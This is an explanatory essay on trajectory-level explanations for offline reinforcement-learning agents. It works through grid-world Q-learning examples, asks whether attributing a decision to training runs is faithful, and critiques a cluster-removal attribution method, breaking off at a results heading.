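# Trajectory-level explanations in offline reinforcement learning and their faithfulness

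## Offline reinforcement learning and the explanations offered for its agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience, without trying actions itself during training. The approach suits fields such as healthcare and autonomous driving, where letting a partly trained agent experiment would be expensive or dangerous. People in those fields also want to know why an agent acts as it does, and one way to explain an action is to identify the recorded runs, or trajectories, that led to it. Such an explanation is a claim about causes, and it can be wrong even when it has high plausibility, meaning that people find it convincing. Its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what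 produced the decision.

### An agent on a grid

*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) proposed trajectory-level explanations for offline agents and illustrated them on a navigation task in a 7-by-7 grid. The grid has a few goal cells, one lava cell, and some cells blocked by walls.

At each step, the agent is in a *state*, here the cell it occupies, and takes an *action* (up, down, left or right). It then receives a numerical *reward*, whose total over the run it tries to maximize. Reaching a goal gives +1, falling into the lava gives −1, and any other move gives −0.1, so short routes are better than long ones. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A *trajectory* records what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it received at each step of one run. On the grid, an observation is the agent's position,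 while in a video game it is an image of the screen. The training data consisted of 60 trajectories that other agents had produced on the same grid, some ending at a goal and some in the lava.

The trained agent moves right from cell (1,1). Deshmukh and colleagues' method attributes this choice to a group of training trajectories. Of the three they show, one passes through (1,1) and the other two pass through distant parts of the grid. A trajectory can affect the agent's choice in a cell it never visited because of how offline agents learn.

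### How reward spreads backwards

Many agents work by estimating *action values*. The action value Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects from taking action a in state s and following its policy afterwards. With a good table of these values the choice of action is easy: look up the current state and take the action with the highest entry. Q-learning builds the table from single recorded steps. Each step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and the update, as Murphy gives it in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is

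Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old estimate. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, and the fresh one consists of the reward just received plus the best value on record for the state that came next. The value of one state therefore depends on the value of its successor, and every update carries information one step back along the path.

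Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 beyond the far end. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 1, and every value in the table starts at zero. After the first run, moving forward has a value of 1 in the last cell and still zero in the other two. After the second run, its value in the middle cell is 0.9, and after the third, its value in the first cell is 0.81.

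The same arithmetic explains the distant trajectories, as an invented data set of two runs on the grid shows. It uses Murphy's settings and the grid's rewards. In the lava run, the agent starts at (1,1), moves right into a neighbouring cell X, then steps into the lava. In the goal run, the agent starts somewhere else, reaches X from another side, then steps onto a goal. Repeated updates give the step from X to the goal a value of 1 and the step from X into the lava a value of −1. The best value at X is 1, so moving right from (1,1) is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. Neither run contains any other action at (1,1), so up, down and left keep their starting value of zero, and the agent moves right.

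If the agent is retrained without the goal run, the best value at X is zero, the value of the actions never tried there. Moving right from (1,1) is then worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.1, less than the three untried directions, so the agent no longer moves right. Its original choice at (1,1) therefore depended on the goal run, even though that run never passed through (1,1).

The lava run matters just as much, although it ended badly, because it holds the only record that moving right from (1,1) leads to X. Without it, all four actions at (1,1) tie at zero. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a reproduction of the original work, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) found a similar tie in the real task. They traced the move right to eight trajectories, and an agent retrained without the group that contained them rated all four directions at (1,1) equally good. The action chosen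 in a tie depends on how the program breaks it, so a changed action there is weaker evidence than a changed preference would be.

When both runs are in the training data, the agent takes a route from (1,1) through X to the goal that appears in neither. Murphy notes that methods in this family can "stitch" mediocre trajectories together into a better one. Several runs may therefore each contribute a different piece to a decision, and none of them has to resemble the behaviour it helped produce.

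Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how far states were from the trajectories attributed to them. On a larger grid, 11 by 11, with 300 trajectories, they averaged the walking distance from a state to the cells of each attributed trajectory, counting the distance as zero if the trajectory passed through the state. For most states the result exceeded six steps. That fits the backward spread of reward, but it is weak evidence for any particular attribution, because a handful of trajectories drawn at random on a grid of that size would also lie several steps away.

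The grid agent used a close relative of Q-learning. Deshmukh and colleagues describe its training as model-based, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who had part of the original code, identify the algorithm as Dyna-Q. Dyna-Q keeps a table of values and a second table that records the reward and next state that followed each action. After every ordinary update, it draws recorded steps at random and applies the same formula to them, so rewards affect the values of earlier states in fewer passes through the data.

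In larger tasks a table is infeasible, so a neural network estimates the values instead. An update for one state changes the network's weights, which also determine the values of other states. A trajectory can therefore change a decision even when no chain of shared cells connects the two.

### What changes when the data are fixed

The Q-learning update can use recorded steps that the agent did not take itself. Murphy points out that these steps can come from older versions of the policy or from the logs of an unrelated system. Algorithms that can learn from such steps are called *off-policy*, and many of them keep collecting new data as they learn. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the word *offline* for the stricter case in which the agent learns only from a fixed data set. The people or systems that chose the actions in that data set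 followed a *behaviour policy*, which is often unknown.

An offline agent cannot test its value estimates by acting, so it keeps mistakes that an online agent would eventually correct by trying the overrated action and receiving a poor reward. The maximum in the update makes this worse because it selects the highest estimate, even if that estimate is high only by chance, and the update passes it back to earlier states. The learned policy may also lead into states that the data do not cover, a mismatch known as *distributional shift*, as *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. Values can be arbitrarily wrong for actions far from any in the data, according to *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

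Offline algorithms therefore add some form of caution. Some keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, and others subtract a penalty where the estimates are uncertain. Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours relative to the values of actions in the data.

In states that the dataset covers well, the agent's choice depends mostly on the recorded outcomes, but in poorly covered states it may depend more on the starting values, the penalty or how the network extrapolates. In the two-run example without the goal run, the agent stopped moving right only because untried actions started at zero. If they had started at −2, moving right would have been worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1, which is more than the untried directions, and the agent would have kept moving right. An explanation method that must always return some trajectories will return them even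 in poorly covered states.

### Why "which data caused this?" has an answer

To ask which data caused a decision is to ask how the agent would have differed if the data had been different. With a fixed data set the comparison is easy to define. Let D be the data, τ a trajectory in it, and F some measurement of the trained agent, such as its value for moving right at (1,1). The effect of τ is then

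F(agent trained on D) − F(agent trained on D without τ)

with the algorithm and all other settings the same on both sides. Deleting τ cannot alter the other trajectories, which are already on file.

In online training, each experience changes the policy, and the changed policy determines which experiences come next. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) uses a bandit to illustrate the difficulty this creates. A bandit is a task in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the reward. Suppose the learner is equally likely to pull either of two arms at first, pulls the first arm and wins. Under Rege's update rule, with a learning rate of 0.5, its chance of pulling that arm again rises from 50 to 73 per cent. It then pulls once more, learns from the result and stops.

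There are two ways to ask what the opening win contributed. *Replay* cancels the first update but keeps the second pull exactly as it happened. *Recollection* also cancels the first update, but lets the learner, back at even odds, pull again, so it may choose the other arm and learn from a different result. Rege proves that the two methods use the same data if later data do not depend on the learner, a condition that a fixed data set meets. In online training, the two can differ, and Rege constructs a bandit in which the same experience has a helpful effect under replay and a harmful one under recollection. In general, even the replay results for every possible continuation do not determine the answer under recollection.

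*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a circular dependency between data and policy in online reinforcement learning, and warns that influence scores that ignore it may contain errors that compound from round to round. It avoids this problem by tracing influence only within a single round of training, during which the collected data stay fixed. *RL-IF* (2026) extends attribution across several rounds, where an experience can have effects through later updates and, in principle, through the data that the altered policy collects.

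Rege separates any attribution question into three parts: what one perturbs, what happens to later data, and which result one measures. Offline training settles the second part because the data set is fixed, but researchers must still choose whether to remove a single step, a whole trajectory or a group of trajectories, and whether to measure an action, a value or the total reward. Training also involves random choices, so two agents trained on identical data can differ, and a comparison has to separate that variation from the effect of the removed data. The 60 grid trajectories came from agents that had themselves learned, and removing one from the data set does not show what those agents would have done if that run had never taken place.

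### Three meanings of "trajectory-level explanation"

*Trajectory attribution* explains a decision by the training trajectories held responsible for it. The explanation of the move right at (1,1) is an example. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, class such methods as dataset-level, alongside methods that score individual training examples. These explanations make a claim about how the agent was trained, so the direct way to check them is to change the training data and train again. Deshmukh and colleagues do this by removing whole groups of similar trajectories.

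A *policy summary* also consists of runs, but it shows what an agent does, not what made it behave that way. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes summaries made of selected sequences of states and actions, meant to give an overview of the agent's capabilities. On the grid, a summary might consist of three routes that the trained agent takes from different corners. Drawn as arrows across the cells, these would look just like the attributed training trajectories. A summary can represent the agent's behaviour perfectly without containing any run the agent learned from, so its accuracy is not evidence of what caused that behaviour.

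Other explanations point to *earlier steps of the current run*. This makes little sense for the grid agent, because its table uses only the present cell. It moves right from (1,1) however it got there. Many other agents take recent history as input. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agent for the submarine game Seaquest four successive frames at a time. The decision transformer, an offline method that Murphy covers, predicts each action from the run so far and the reward still to be earned. For agents like these, one can ask which earlier steps shaped the present action and test the answer by altering those steps, without retraining the agent.

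Some methods instead identify the steps that decided a run's outcome. Cheng and colleagues describe StateMask, which trains a second network to substitute random actions at steps where this barely affects the final reward. The remaining steps count as critical. A step can be critical to the outcome without helping to explain why the agent chose a particular action later.

Saliency maps are the more familiar way to explain an agent that works from images. They mark the parts of the current observation that most affect the agent's decision, for example by blurring patches of a game screen and recording how the policy responds. Deshmukh and colleagues offer trajectory attribution as a complement to these maps. A saliency map might show that a submarine agent turned left in response to an enemy at the left edge of the screen, but it could not show which recorded runs the agent learned from when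 it learned to turn towards enemies. In the grid environment, a saliency map would have almost nothing to mark, because the whole observation is the agent's position.

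## What it means for an explanation of an agent to be faithful

Someone who sees a recorded run that turns right at (1,1) and then reaches a goal will probably accept it as the explanation for the grid agent's move right, even if the run had no effect on the agent. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, because an explanation can have either one without the other. The paper is about language-processing software, but the distinction does not depend on text.

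Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that writes a justification for each decision. The component learns from justifications that people wrote, so its text resembles human reasons, but nothing in its training ties that text to how the system reached its decision. Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do serious harm. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may believe that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since an implausible one would at least prompt questions.

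### Why approval cannot measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgments of an explanation's quality as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to score against. Reference answers written by people describe what a model ought to do, but a method must also explain the model's mistakes. If the grid agent walked into the lava, the faithful explanation might be a strange collection of runs, and a reader who expected sensible ones would rate it poorly.

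An explanation can also help users perform better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each decision. It highlights random meaningful words when the decision is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlighted words had mattered to the model.

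The argument applies only to people's impressions of an explanation. Anyone can still work through the updates of a small grid by hand and find exactly which runs a value depends on. People can also use an explanation to predict what an agent will do, which is a different task from rating the explanation.

A design that looks transparent also needs testing. Some researchers treated attention mechanisms, which assign weights to parts of a model's input, as inherently interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg point to later work that cast doubt on whether those weights show what drives a prediction.

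### The assumptions behind existing tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers instead test for properties they think a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions, without claiming that the assumptions are true. Each assumption becomes problematic when the explanation consists of training trajectories.

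The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. But two grid agents can learn identical policies from entirely different recorded runs. A method that correctly identified the runs each agent learned from would give different explanations for the two agents, and so would be judged unfaithful.

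According to the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so similar cases should receive similar explanations. In the two-run data set, the lava run led from (1,1) to the neighbouring cell X, and the goal run led from X to a goal. If the goal lies to the right of X, the trained agent moves right in both cells. The move at (1,1) depends on both runs, but the move at X depends only on the goal run, so the correct attributions differ between neighbouring cells with the same action.

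The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Erasure tests rely on this assumption. In these tests, researchers delete the parts that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two such measures. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the model's output changes without the top-ranked parts, and *sufficiency* is how well those parts alone reproduce the original output. Many fidelity scores use such deletions. In trajectory attribution, the parts are recorded runs, and researchers delete some of them and retrain.

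### A run that looks like the reason

Independence fails as soon as runs overlap. We can see this by adding a third run to the lava run and the goal run. This *direct run* starts at (1,1), moves right into X and steps onto the goal. With the settings unchanged, retraining after various deletions gives these results.

| Runs removed | Value of moving right at (1,1) | Action at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
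| None | 0.8 | Right |
| Direct run | 0.8 | Right |
| Lava run | 0.8 | Right |
| Goal run | 0.8 | Right |
| Lava run and goal run | 0.8 | Right |
| Direct run and goal run | −0.1 | Tie between up, down and left |
| Direct run and lava run | 0 (never tried) | Tie between all four |

The direct run is by far the most plausible explanation of the move right, since it shows the agent's own route from (1,1) to the goal. Removing it changes nothing, because the lava run also contains the step from (1,1) to X, and the goal run the step from X to the goal. When an action in a given cell always has the same result and training continues until the values settle, the table depends on which steps are in the data, not on how often they occur. A neural network would be more sensitive to repetition, so removing the direct run might shift its values a little.

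Removing only one of the three runs does not change the action, so their separate effects add up to zero, as if the data had no influence on the decision. But removing the direct run and the goal run together does change the action.

The direct run is still a good explanation in one respect, because an agent trained on it alone moves right from (1,1) with the same value of 0.8. The run is therefore sufficient for the decision, but it is not necessary, since the agent would have moved right without it. A caption such as "the agent moved right because of this run" could be read as claiming either sufficiency or necessity.

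A single counterexample like this shows that a method is not faithful in every case. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to have such counterexamples, because an explanation is an approximation that leaves something out. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead for ways to show that a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be reliable only for some models, tasks or regions of the input. For an offline agent, a method could be trustworthy in states that many different runs cover and poor in states that few runs reach, or the reverse, so researchers have to measure its faithfulness in each case.

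### How readers supply intentions

Even a true account of what caused a decision can mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that people take a chain of causes from an explanation and also attribute beliefs and goals to whatever produced the behaviour. They cite a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people attributed emotions and intentions to moving geometric shapes.

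Jacovi and Goldberg's main case is a text classifier with two parts. A selector highlights some words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had counted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably used nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg show that the highlights can still be misleading. Suppose the system has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews, and to highlight the words that people would highlight. Given a favourable review of a film about Iranian history whose writer was "disappointed" only by its length, the selector may react to "Iran" but highlight "disappointed". The predictor then labels the review negative. A reader would think the system had only misread "disappointed", and would not learn about the association with "Iran".

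The positions of highlighted words can also reveal a system's decision, even without the words themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess the decision from these positions alone. On news articles, where chance would give 25 per cent, it was right 35 to 42 per cent of the time across three systems. They note that nothing in the design prevented the predictors from using this pattern, though the result does not prove that they did.

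They therefore redefine a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes the causes of the decision, and call it *aligned* if the system also behaves as people infer from the explanation. When the grid agent acts, it looks up four numbers and no longer uses the recordings. But someone who sees the direct run beside the agent's identical route is likely to infer that the agent remembers the run and copies it. The same person may dismiss a run through distant cells that did affect the decision.

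Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy for text is to claim less and check the claim. The model first decides using the full text, and the selector then looks for a highlight that alone leads the model to the same decision. The highlight is evidence for the decision but may not include everything the model used. The equivalent for trajectories would be to choose some runs, train a new agent on those alone and confirm that it takes the same action, a test the direct run would pass.

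### Three questions in one "why"

"Why did the agent move right?" can be a question about its training, its present situation or the outcome it is heading for. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished the first two in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with a thermostat that turns on the heating when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is whatever someone did earlier to connect the thermostat to the heater, so that cold turns on the heater and not the washing machine. Dretske later used the example of a computer cursor in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

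*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes Dretske's case of a rat that learns to press a lever for food, which it receives only if it presses while a light is on. At first, the light produces an internal state in the rat that has no connection with the lever. After enough rewards, that state causes the rat to press. The light triggers each press, and the history of rewards explains why the light has this effect.

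For the grid agent, the triggering cause of the move right is the observation that it is in (1,1), which selects one row of its table. The structuring cause is whatever filled that row. Trajectory attribution only partly answers the question about training, because the row also depends on the learning algorithm, the starting values and the designers' decision to penalize each move by 0.1, none of which appears in a list of runs.

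At (1,1) the agent values moving right most, but the value of 0.8 does not identify the outcome that makes the move valuable. We can find that outcome by following the highest values forward, from (1,1) to X and from X to the goal. An agent that searched ahead through a model of its environment before each move would make explicit predictions that we could inspect. Dyna-Q has such a model but uses it only to update its table of values.

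Sometimes no outcome explains an agent's choice. With the direct run and the goal run removed, the agent chooses among up, down and left because their values are still zero, while the value of moving right has fallen to −0.1. The data don't record what happens after an untried action, so following the values forward from one doesn't lead to an outcome. It would be false to say that the agent was heading for the other goal, even though that might sound convincing.

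### An agent's reasons, or only their origin

Whether a list of trajectories can supply an agent's reasons depends on what a reason is. "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (Davidson, 1963; reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) analyses a person's reason as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A man flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on. Flipping it also alerts a prowler, but his reason does not explain the act when it is described as alerting a prowler. Similarly, moving right from (1,1) also brings the agent next to the lava, but its values do not favour the move for that reason.

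Davidson then argues that the pair must also cause the action, because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. A plausible trajectory makes this distinction easy to miss. The direct run shows that moving right from (1,1) is a good idea, which would justify the move, but it doesn't show that the run caused the agent to make it.

In Dretske's theory, an agent's training history is part of what makes an internal state a reason for its actions. As Lockery and Stich explain it, a rat's internal state counts as a simple belief that a light is on only because it came to control the rat's lever pressing through its correlation with the light. Butlin (2022) applies this theory to machine learning in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. He finds it too broad, since an image classifier also learns to produce outputs in response to internal states that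 correlate with its inputs. He therefore adds that a system must produce outputs because they contribute to later success, and argues that reinforcement learning meets this requirement. Q-learning passes credit for a reward back to the actions that led to it, so the system comes to select those actions for their later results.

Butlin's main example is a program that learned Atari games by playing them, whereas an offline agent learns from actions that others took. The difference seems unimportant here because the same update applies to recorded steps, and their recorded consequences still determine the values. The grid agent moves right because, in the data, moving right led to X and a step from X led to the goal. In the original two-run data set, the lava run and the goal run record those facts, so on this view the list of those runs gives the agent's reasons.

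Ludwig objects that people who ask for someone's reasons are not asking how that person learned. If we discovered that a man came into existence five minutes ago with beliefs and desires, they would still explain what he does, although he has no learning history. Similarly, if someone typed the grid agent's table of values into a new program, the program would move right from (1,1) because moving right is worth 0.8 and the alternatives are worth zero, even though it was not trained on any trajectory.

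Ludwig also points out that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. The belief that someone has insulted you may lead to retaliation or to nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. The same is true of recorded runs. In the two-run data set, the lava run supports moving right only if the goal run is also present, and counts against it otherwise, so a reader who is shown one run by itself cannot tell which way it counted.

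*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a further, widespread complaint about Dretske's account, that it explains why a type of internal state causes a type of movement but not what caused one particular movement. Trajectory attribution has the same limit. It can explain why the agent tends to move right in (1,1), but if the agent chooses partly at random, its training data cannot fully explain why it moved right on one occasion and up on the next.

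The typed table seems to show that trajectories alone cannot supply reasons in Davidson's sense. The grid agent's rewards define success and are the closest thing it has to an attitude. Its values estimate how much success will follow each action and are the closest thing it has to a belief. The trained agent and the program with the typed table have the same values, so any explanation based on what those values favour must apply to both, yet only the trained agent has trajectories to cite. Butlin's argument bears on whether it makes sense to attribute goals to a system at all, but it does not make a particular run the goal. A list of trajectories explains where the agent's values came from, and an explanation of its reasons must also include what those values now favour.

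Causation alone is not quite enough, even for an account of origins. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes Davidson's later case of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, although he never chose to let go. His desire and belief caused the act, but in the wrong way. Similarly, deleting any run from the training data can change which steps the program later draws at random, and the new order may alter a close decision. The deletion would then have a real effect unrelated to what the run recorded.

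### What a claim of faithfulness has to specify

The claim that an explanation is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies which question the explanation answers. The question includes an alternative action, or *foil*, since "why right?" usually means "why right rather than something else?" Jacovi and Goldberg give the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which explains why he drank water rather than nothing but not why he chose water over tea. On the grid, recorded runs that went up from (1,1) are directly relevant to "why right rather than up?" but may be irrelevant to "why right rather than left?"

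The right intervention depends on what the explanation claims. Testing a claim about training requires changing the training data and training a new agent, whereas a claim about what triggered an action is tested by changing the observation given to the same agent. Using the wrong test gives misleading results. For example, overwriting the value of the step from X to the goal in the finished table would not change the move at (1,1), because that row already holds its own 0.8, but it would be wrong to conclude that the goal had never mattered. The size of the deletion also matters, because removing one run had no effect in the three-run example but removing two did.

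A result also needs *a comparison*. Suppose the goal run takes a detour from X through one more cell before reaching the goal. Removing the direct run would then lower the value of moving right from 0.8 to 0.62, but the agent would still move right. The direct run therefore has a clear effect on the agent's values but none on its actions. If training involves chance, researchers should also compare the retrained agent with agents retrained on the full data and with agents retrained without other runs of similar length.

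Finally, the claim has to cover *a range of states*. On a grid with 40 open cells, a run that changes the action only at (1,1) produces an action contrast, the share of states in which the two agents act differently, of 2.5 per cent. The run would look unimportant by that measure, although it decided the action in question. Another run could produce a large contrast across the grid without changing the action at (1,1).

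For the three-run data set, a complete claim might be that retraining with the same settings but without the direct run and the goal run lowers the value of moving right at (1,1) from 0.8 to −0.1 and changes the action there. Removing only the direct run and retraining with the same settings leaves every value unchanged.

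## Removing groups of trajectories and retraining the agent

With only three recorded runs, one can try every deletion and see which ones change the agent's action. To produce the same kind of explanation for agents trained on hundreds of runs, where there are too many deletions to try, Deshmukh and colleagues sort the runs into groups of similar ones, retrain the agent once without each group, and attribute each decision to one of the groups.

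### The aim and the shortcut

The aim is to find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal from the training data would change the agent's decision in a given state. In the three-run data set, the direct run and the goal run form such a set for the move right at (1,1), because removing both changes the move while removing either one alone does not. But testing a subset means retraining an agent without it, and 60 trajectories have more than 10¹⁸ subsets. Testing only the pairs would take 1,770 agents.

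Deshmukh and colleagues therefore remove whole groups, one at a time, which means retraining the agent ten times on the grid. This shortcut would miss the agent's dependence on the direct run and the goal run if the two fell into different groups, because removing either group alone would not change the action. It would also credit every run in a group of six even if only one of them mattered.

### Turning runs into groups

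The method first turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that a program can measure how similar two trajectories are. The numbers come from a sequence encoder, a neural network that reads a trajectory and outputs a vector for each observation, action and reward in it. A trajectory of T steps has 3T such items, and its embedding t is the average of their vectors:

t = (1/3T) Σₖ [ e(oₖ) + e(aₖ) + e(rₖ) ]

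Here oₖ, aₖ and rₖ are the observation, action and reward at step k, and e gives the encoder's output for an item. Language researchers average word vectors in the same way to represent a sentence.

The encoder is separate from the agent. For the grid, Deshmukh and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on the recorded trajectories. For the larger tasks, they used networks that others had trained: a decision transformer for Seaquest and a similar model, the trajectory transformer, for the simulated robot HalfCheetah. These networks learn to predict parts of a trajectory from what came before. The method therefore assumes that trajectories with similar embeddings also have similar effects on the agent.

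That assumption is doubtful when a decision depends on a combination of runs. In the original two-run data set, the agent moves right at (1,1) only if the data include both the lava run and the goal run. These runs share no steps and end in opposite ways, so an encoder might well place them far apart. Averaging also dilutes brief events. In a stretch of 30 steps, the step in which a submarine explodes supplies only 3 of the 90 vectors, although the vectors for later steps may also contain some information about the explosion.

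A clustering algorithm then sorts the embeddings into groups. The best-known one, k-means, places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps. Deshmukh and colleagues use X-means, an extension that also determines the number of centres. It found 10 clusters on the grid, 8 in Seaquest and 10 in HalfCheetah. They give some clusters labels such as "falling into the lava" and "filling in oxygen". The labels suggest that a person can see what the runs in a cluster have in common, but retraining is needed to test whether those runs affect what the agent learns.

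In the two larger tasks, the clusters consist of fragments of runs. Deshmukh and colleagues cut the Seaquest trajectories into pieces of 30 steps and the HalfCheetah trajectories into pieces of 25, partly to fit the encoders' input size and partly because the clusters came out better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the Seaquest work and got about 24,000 pieces from the 717 runs. Many pieces may contain no reward. What the agent learns from such a piece depends on what happened next, and the clustering may have put the next piece in a different group.

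### Measuring how much the data changed

To prefer small removals over large ones, the method needs a measure of how much each removal changes the data. Deshmukh and colleagues build this from the same embeddings. They add up the embeddings of all the trajectories in a data set and divide by a constant M, which gives a vector s. They then apply a function called softmax, which turns the entries of s into positive numbers that add up to one:

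s = (1/M) Σᵢ tᵢ

dₘ = exp(sₘ / T_soft) / Σₙ exp(sₙ / T_soft)

The vector d is the embedding of the whole data set, with one entry for each feature of the trajectory embeddings. The temperature T_soft controls how strongly the largest entries of s dominate. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, shuffling the trajectories leaves d unchanged.

Since M is a constant, removing a cluster changes s by exactly the sum of the removed embeddings, divided by M. Removing a larger cluster will therefore tend to count as a larger change, as intended. But positive and negative entries in the embeddings can cancel, so removing a large and varied cluster could barely change s. The softmax output also stays the same when every feature changes by the same amount. Deshmukh and colleagues do not give the values of M and T_soft, and their tables do not list cluster sizes, so a reader cannot check how well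 the measure tracks size.

The method compares the full data with each reduced data set by the Wasserstein distance between their embeddings. This distance treats each embedding as a distribution, like a pile of sand spread over several places, and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Moving more sand costs more, and so does moving it further. Deshmukh and colleagues cite a formula that Vallender published in 1974 for distributions on a line. If the features occupy equally spaced points on the line, the formula becomes

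W(p, q) = Σₘ | Pₘ − Qₘ |

where Pₘ is the sum of the first m entries of p, and Qₘ the same for q.

Which cluster's removal counts as the smaller change can depend on how the features are numbered, and the features of a neural network have no natural order. Suppose, as an invented example, that the full data have the embedding (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) without cluster A and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) without cluster B. Removing A moves 0.1 from the first feature to the second, one place away, so the distance is 0.1. Removing B moves 0.1 from the first feature to the third, two places away, so the distance is 0.2. If we swap the second and third features, the distances swap too, and removing B becomes the smaller change.

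Some software avoids this by treating the entries of each embedding as a sample and comparing the sorted values. Clusters A and B would then be equally distant from the full data however we number the features, but the comparison would ignore which feature each value belongs to. The paper does not specify which version it uses. It rescales the distances to lie between 0 and 1, probably by dividing by the largest, since the largest in each table is 1 and none is 0. We can therefore use the published distances to rank the removals within a task, but not to tell whether even the largest distance reflects a big change.

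### Retraining and choosing a cluster

For each cluster, Deshmukh and colleagues train an explanation policy on the data that remain, with the same algorithm, starting weights and settings as for the original agent. This happens only once, and the same retrained agents then serve for every decision. To explain the original agent's action in a state s, the method

1. finds the action that each explanation policy takes in s,
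2. keeps the clusters whose explanation policies differ most from the original agent in that action, including any that tie, and
3. chooses, from those, the cluster whose removal changed the data least.

The original policy is π, and πⱼ is the policy trained without cluster j. The second step keeps the set K of clusters with the largest dist(π(s), πⱼ(s)). The embedding of the full data is d, and dⱼ is the embedding of the data without cluster j. The third step picks the cluster in K with the smallest W(d, dⱼ).

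This rule differs from the stated aim of finding the smallest set that changes the action. It selects the cluster whose removal changes the action most and uses size only to break ties. It also selects only one cluster, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out. If the lava run and the goal run of the two-run example were in separate clusters, removing either would change the action from "right" to another move, but the explanation would mention only one.

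The method depends heavily on how it measures the distance between two actions. The main text only assumes that such a measure exists, and the pseudocode calls a function named "calcActionDistance" that neither it nor the appendix defines. For discrete actions, the obvious choice is 0 if the actions are the same and 1 if they differ, since the paper's measure of action contrast works that way. For continuous actions, the contrast measure uses squared differences. The original code could show which distance was used, but *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* (Feng, Bot and colleagues, 2024) reports that code was provided only for the grid.

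Deshmukh and colleagues show the user only three trajectories from the cluster, chosen by how well they match the context of the decision. Seaquest has about 24,000 pieces in 8 clusters, so an average cluster would hold about 3,000. Retraining tests the effect of removing all of them together. Because the three shown are chosen for their match to the context, they will tend to be plausible whatever they contributed.

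### The experiments

Besides the grid task with 60 trajectories, Deshmukh and colleagues applied the method to two larger tasks. They used 717 trajectories from a public collection for Seaquest and 1,000 for HalfCheetah, where the agent controls a running robot by setting the torques at six joints. They trained the agents for both tasks with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm in which one network estimates action values and another chooses the actions. SAC was designed for agents that keep collecting experience, and it lacks the added safeguards of algorithms made for fixed data.

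The individual explanations are easy to follow. When a Seaquest agent moves left, the explanation is recordings in which the submarine turns to face enemies arriving from the left. In HalfCheetah, an action is six torques that would mean little to most people, and the explanation is recordings of the robot getting up from the floor.

Apart from a small study with people, the evidence that these explanations are right consists of tables with five numbers for each cluster. The first is the retrained agent's own estimate of the total reward it will earn from the start of a run. The second is the action contrast. The third is the average difference in value, as estimated by the original agent, between its own action and the retrained agent's. The last two are the data distance and the share of decisions attributed to the cluster.

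### Results on the grid

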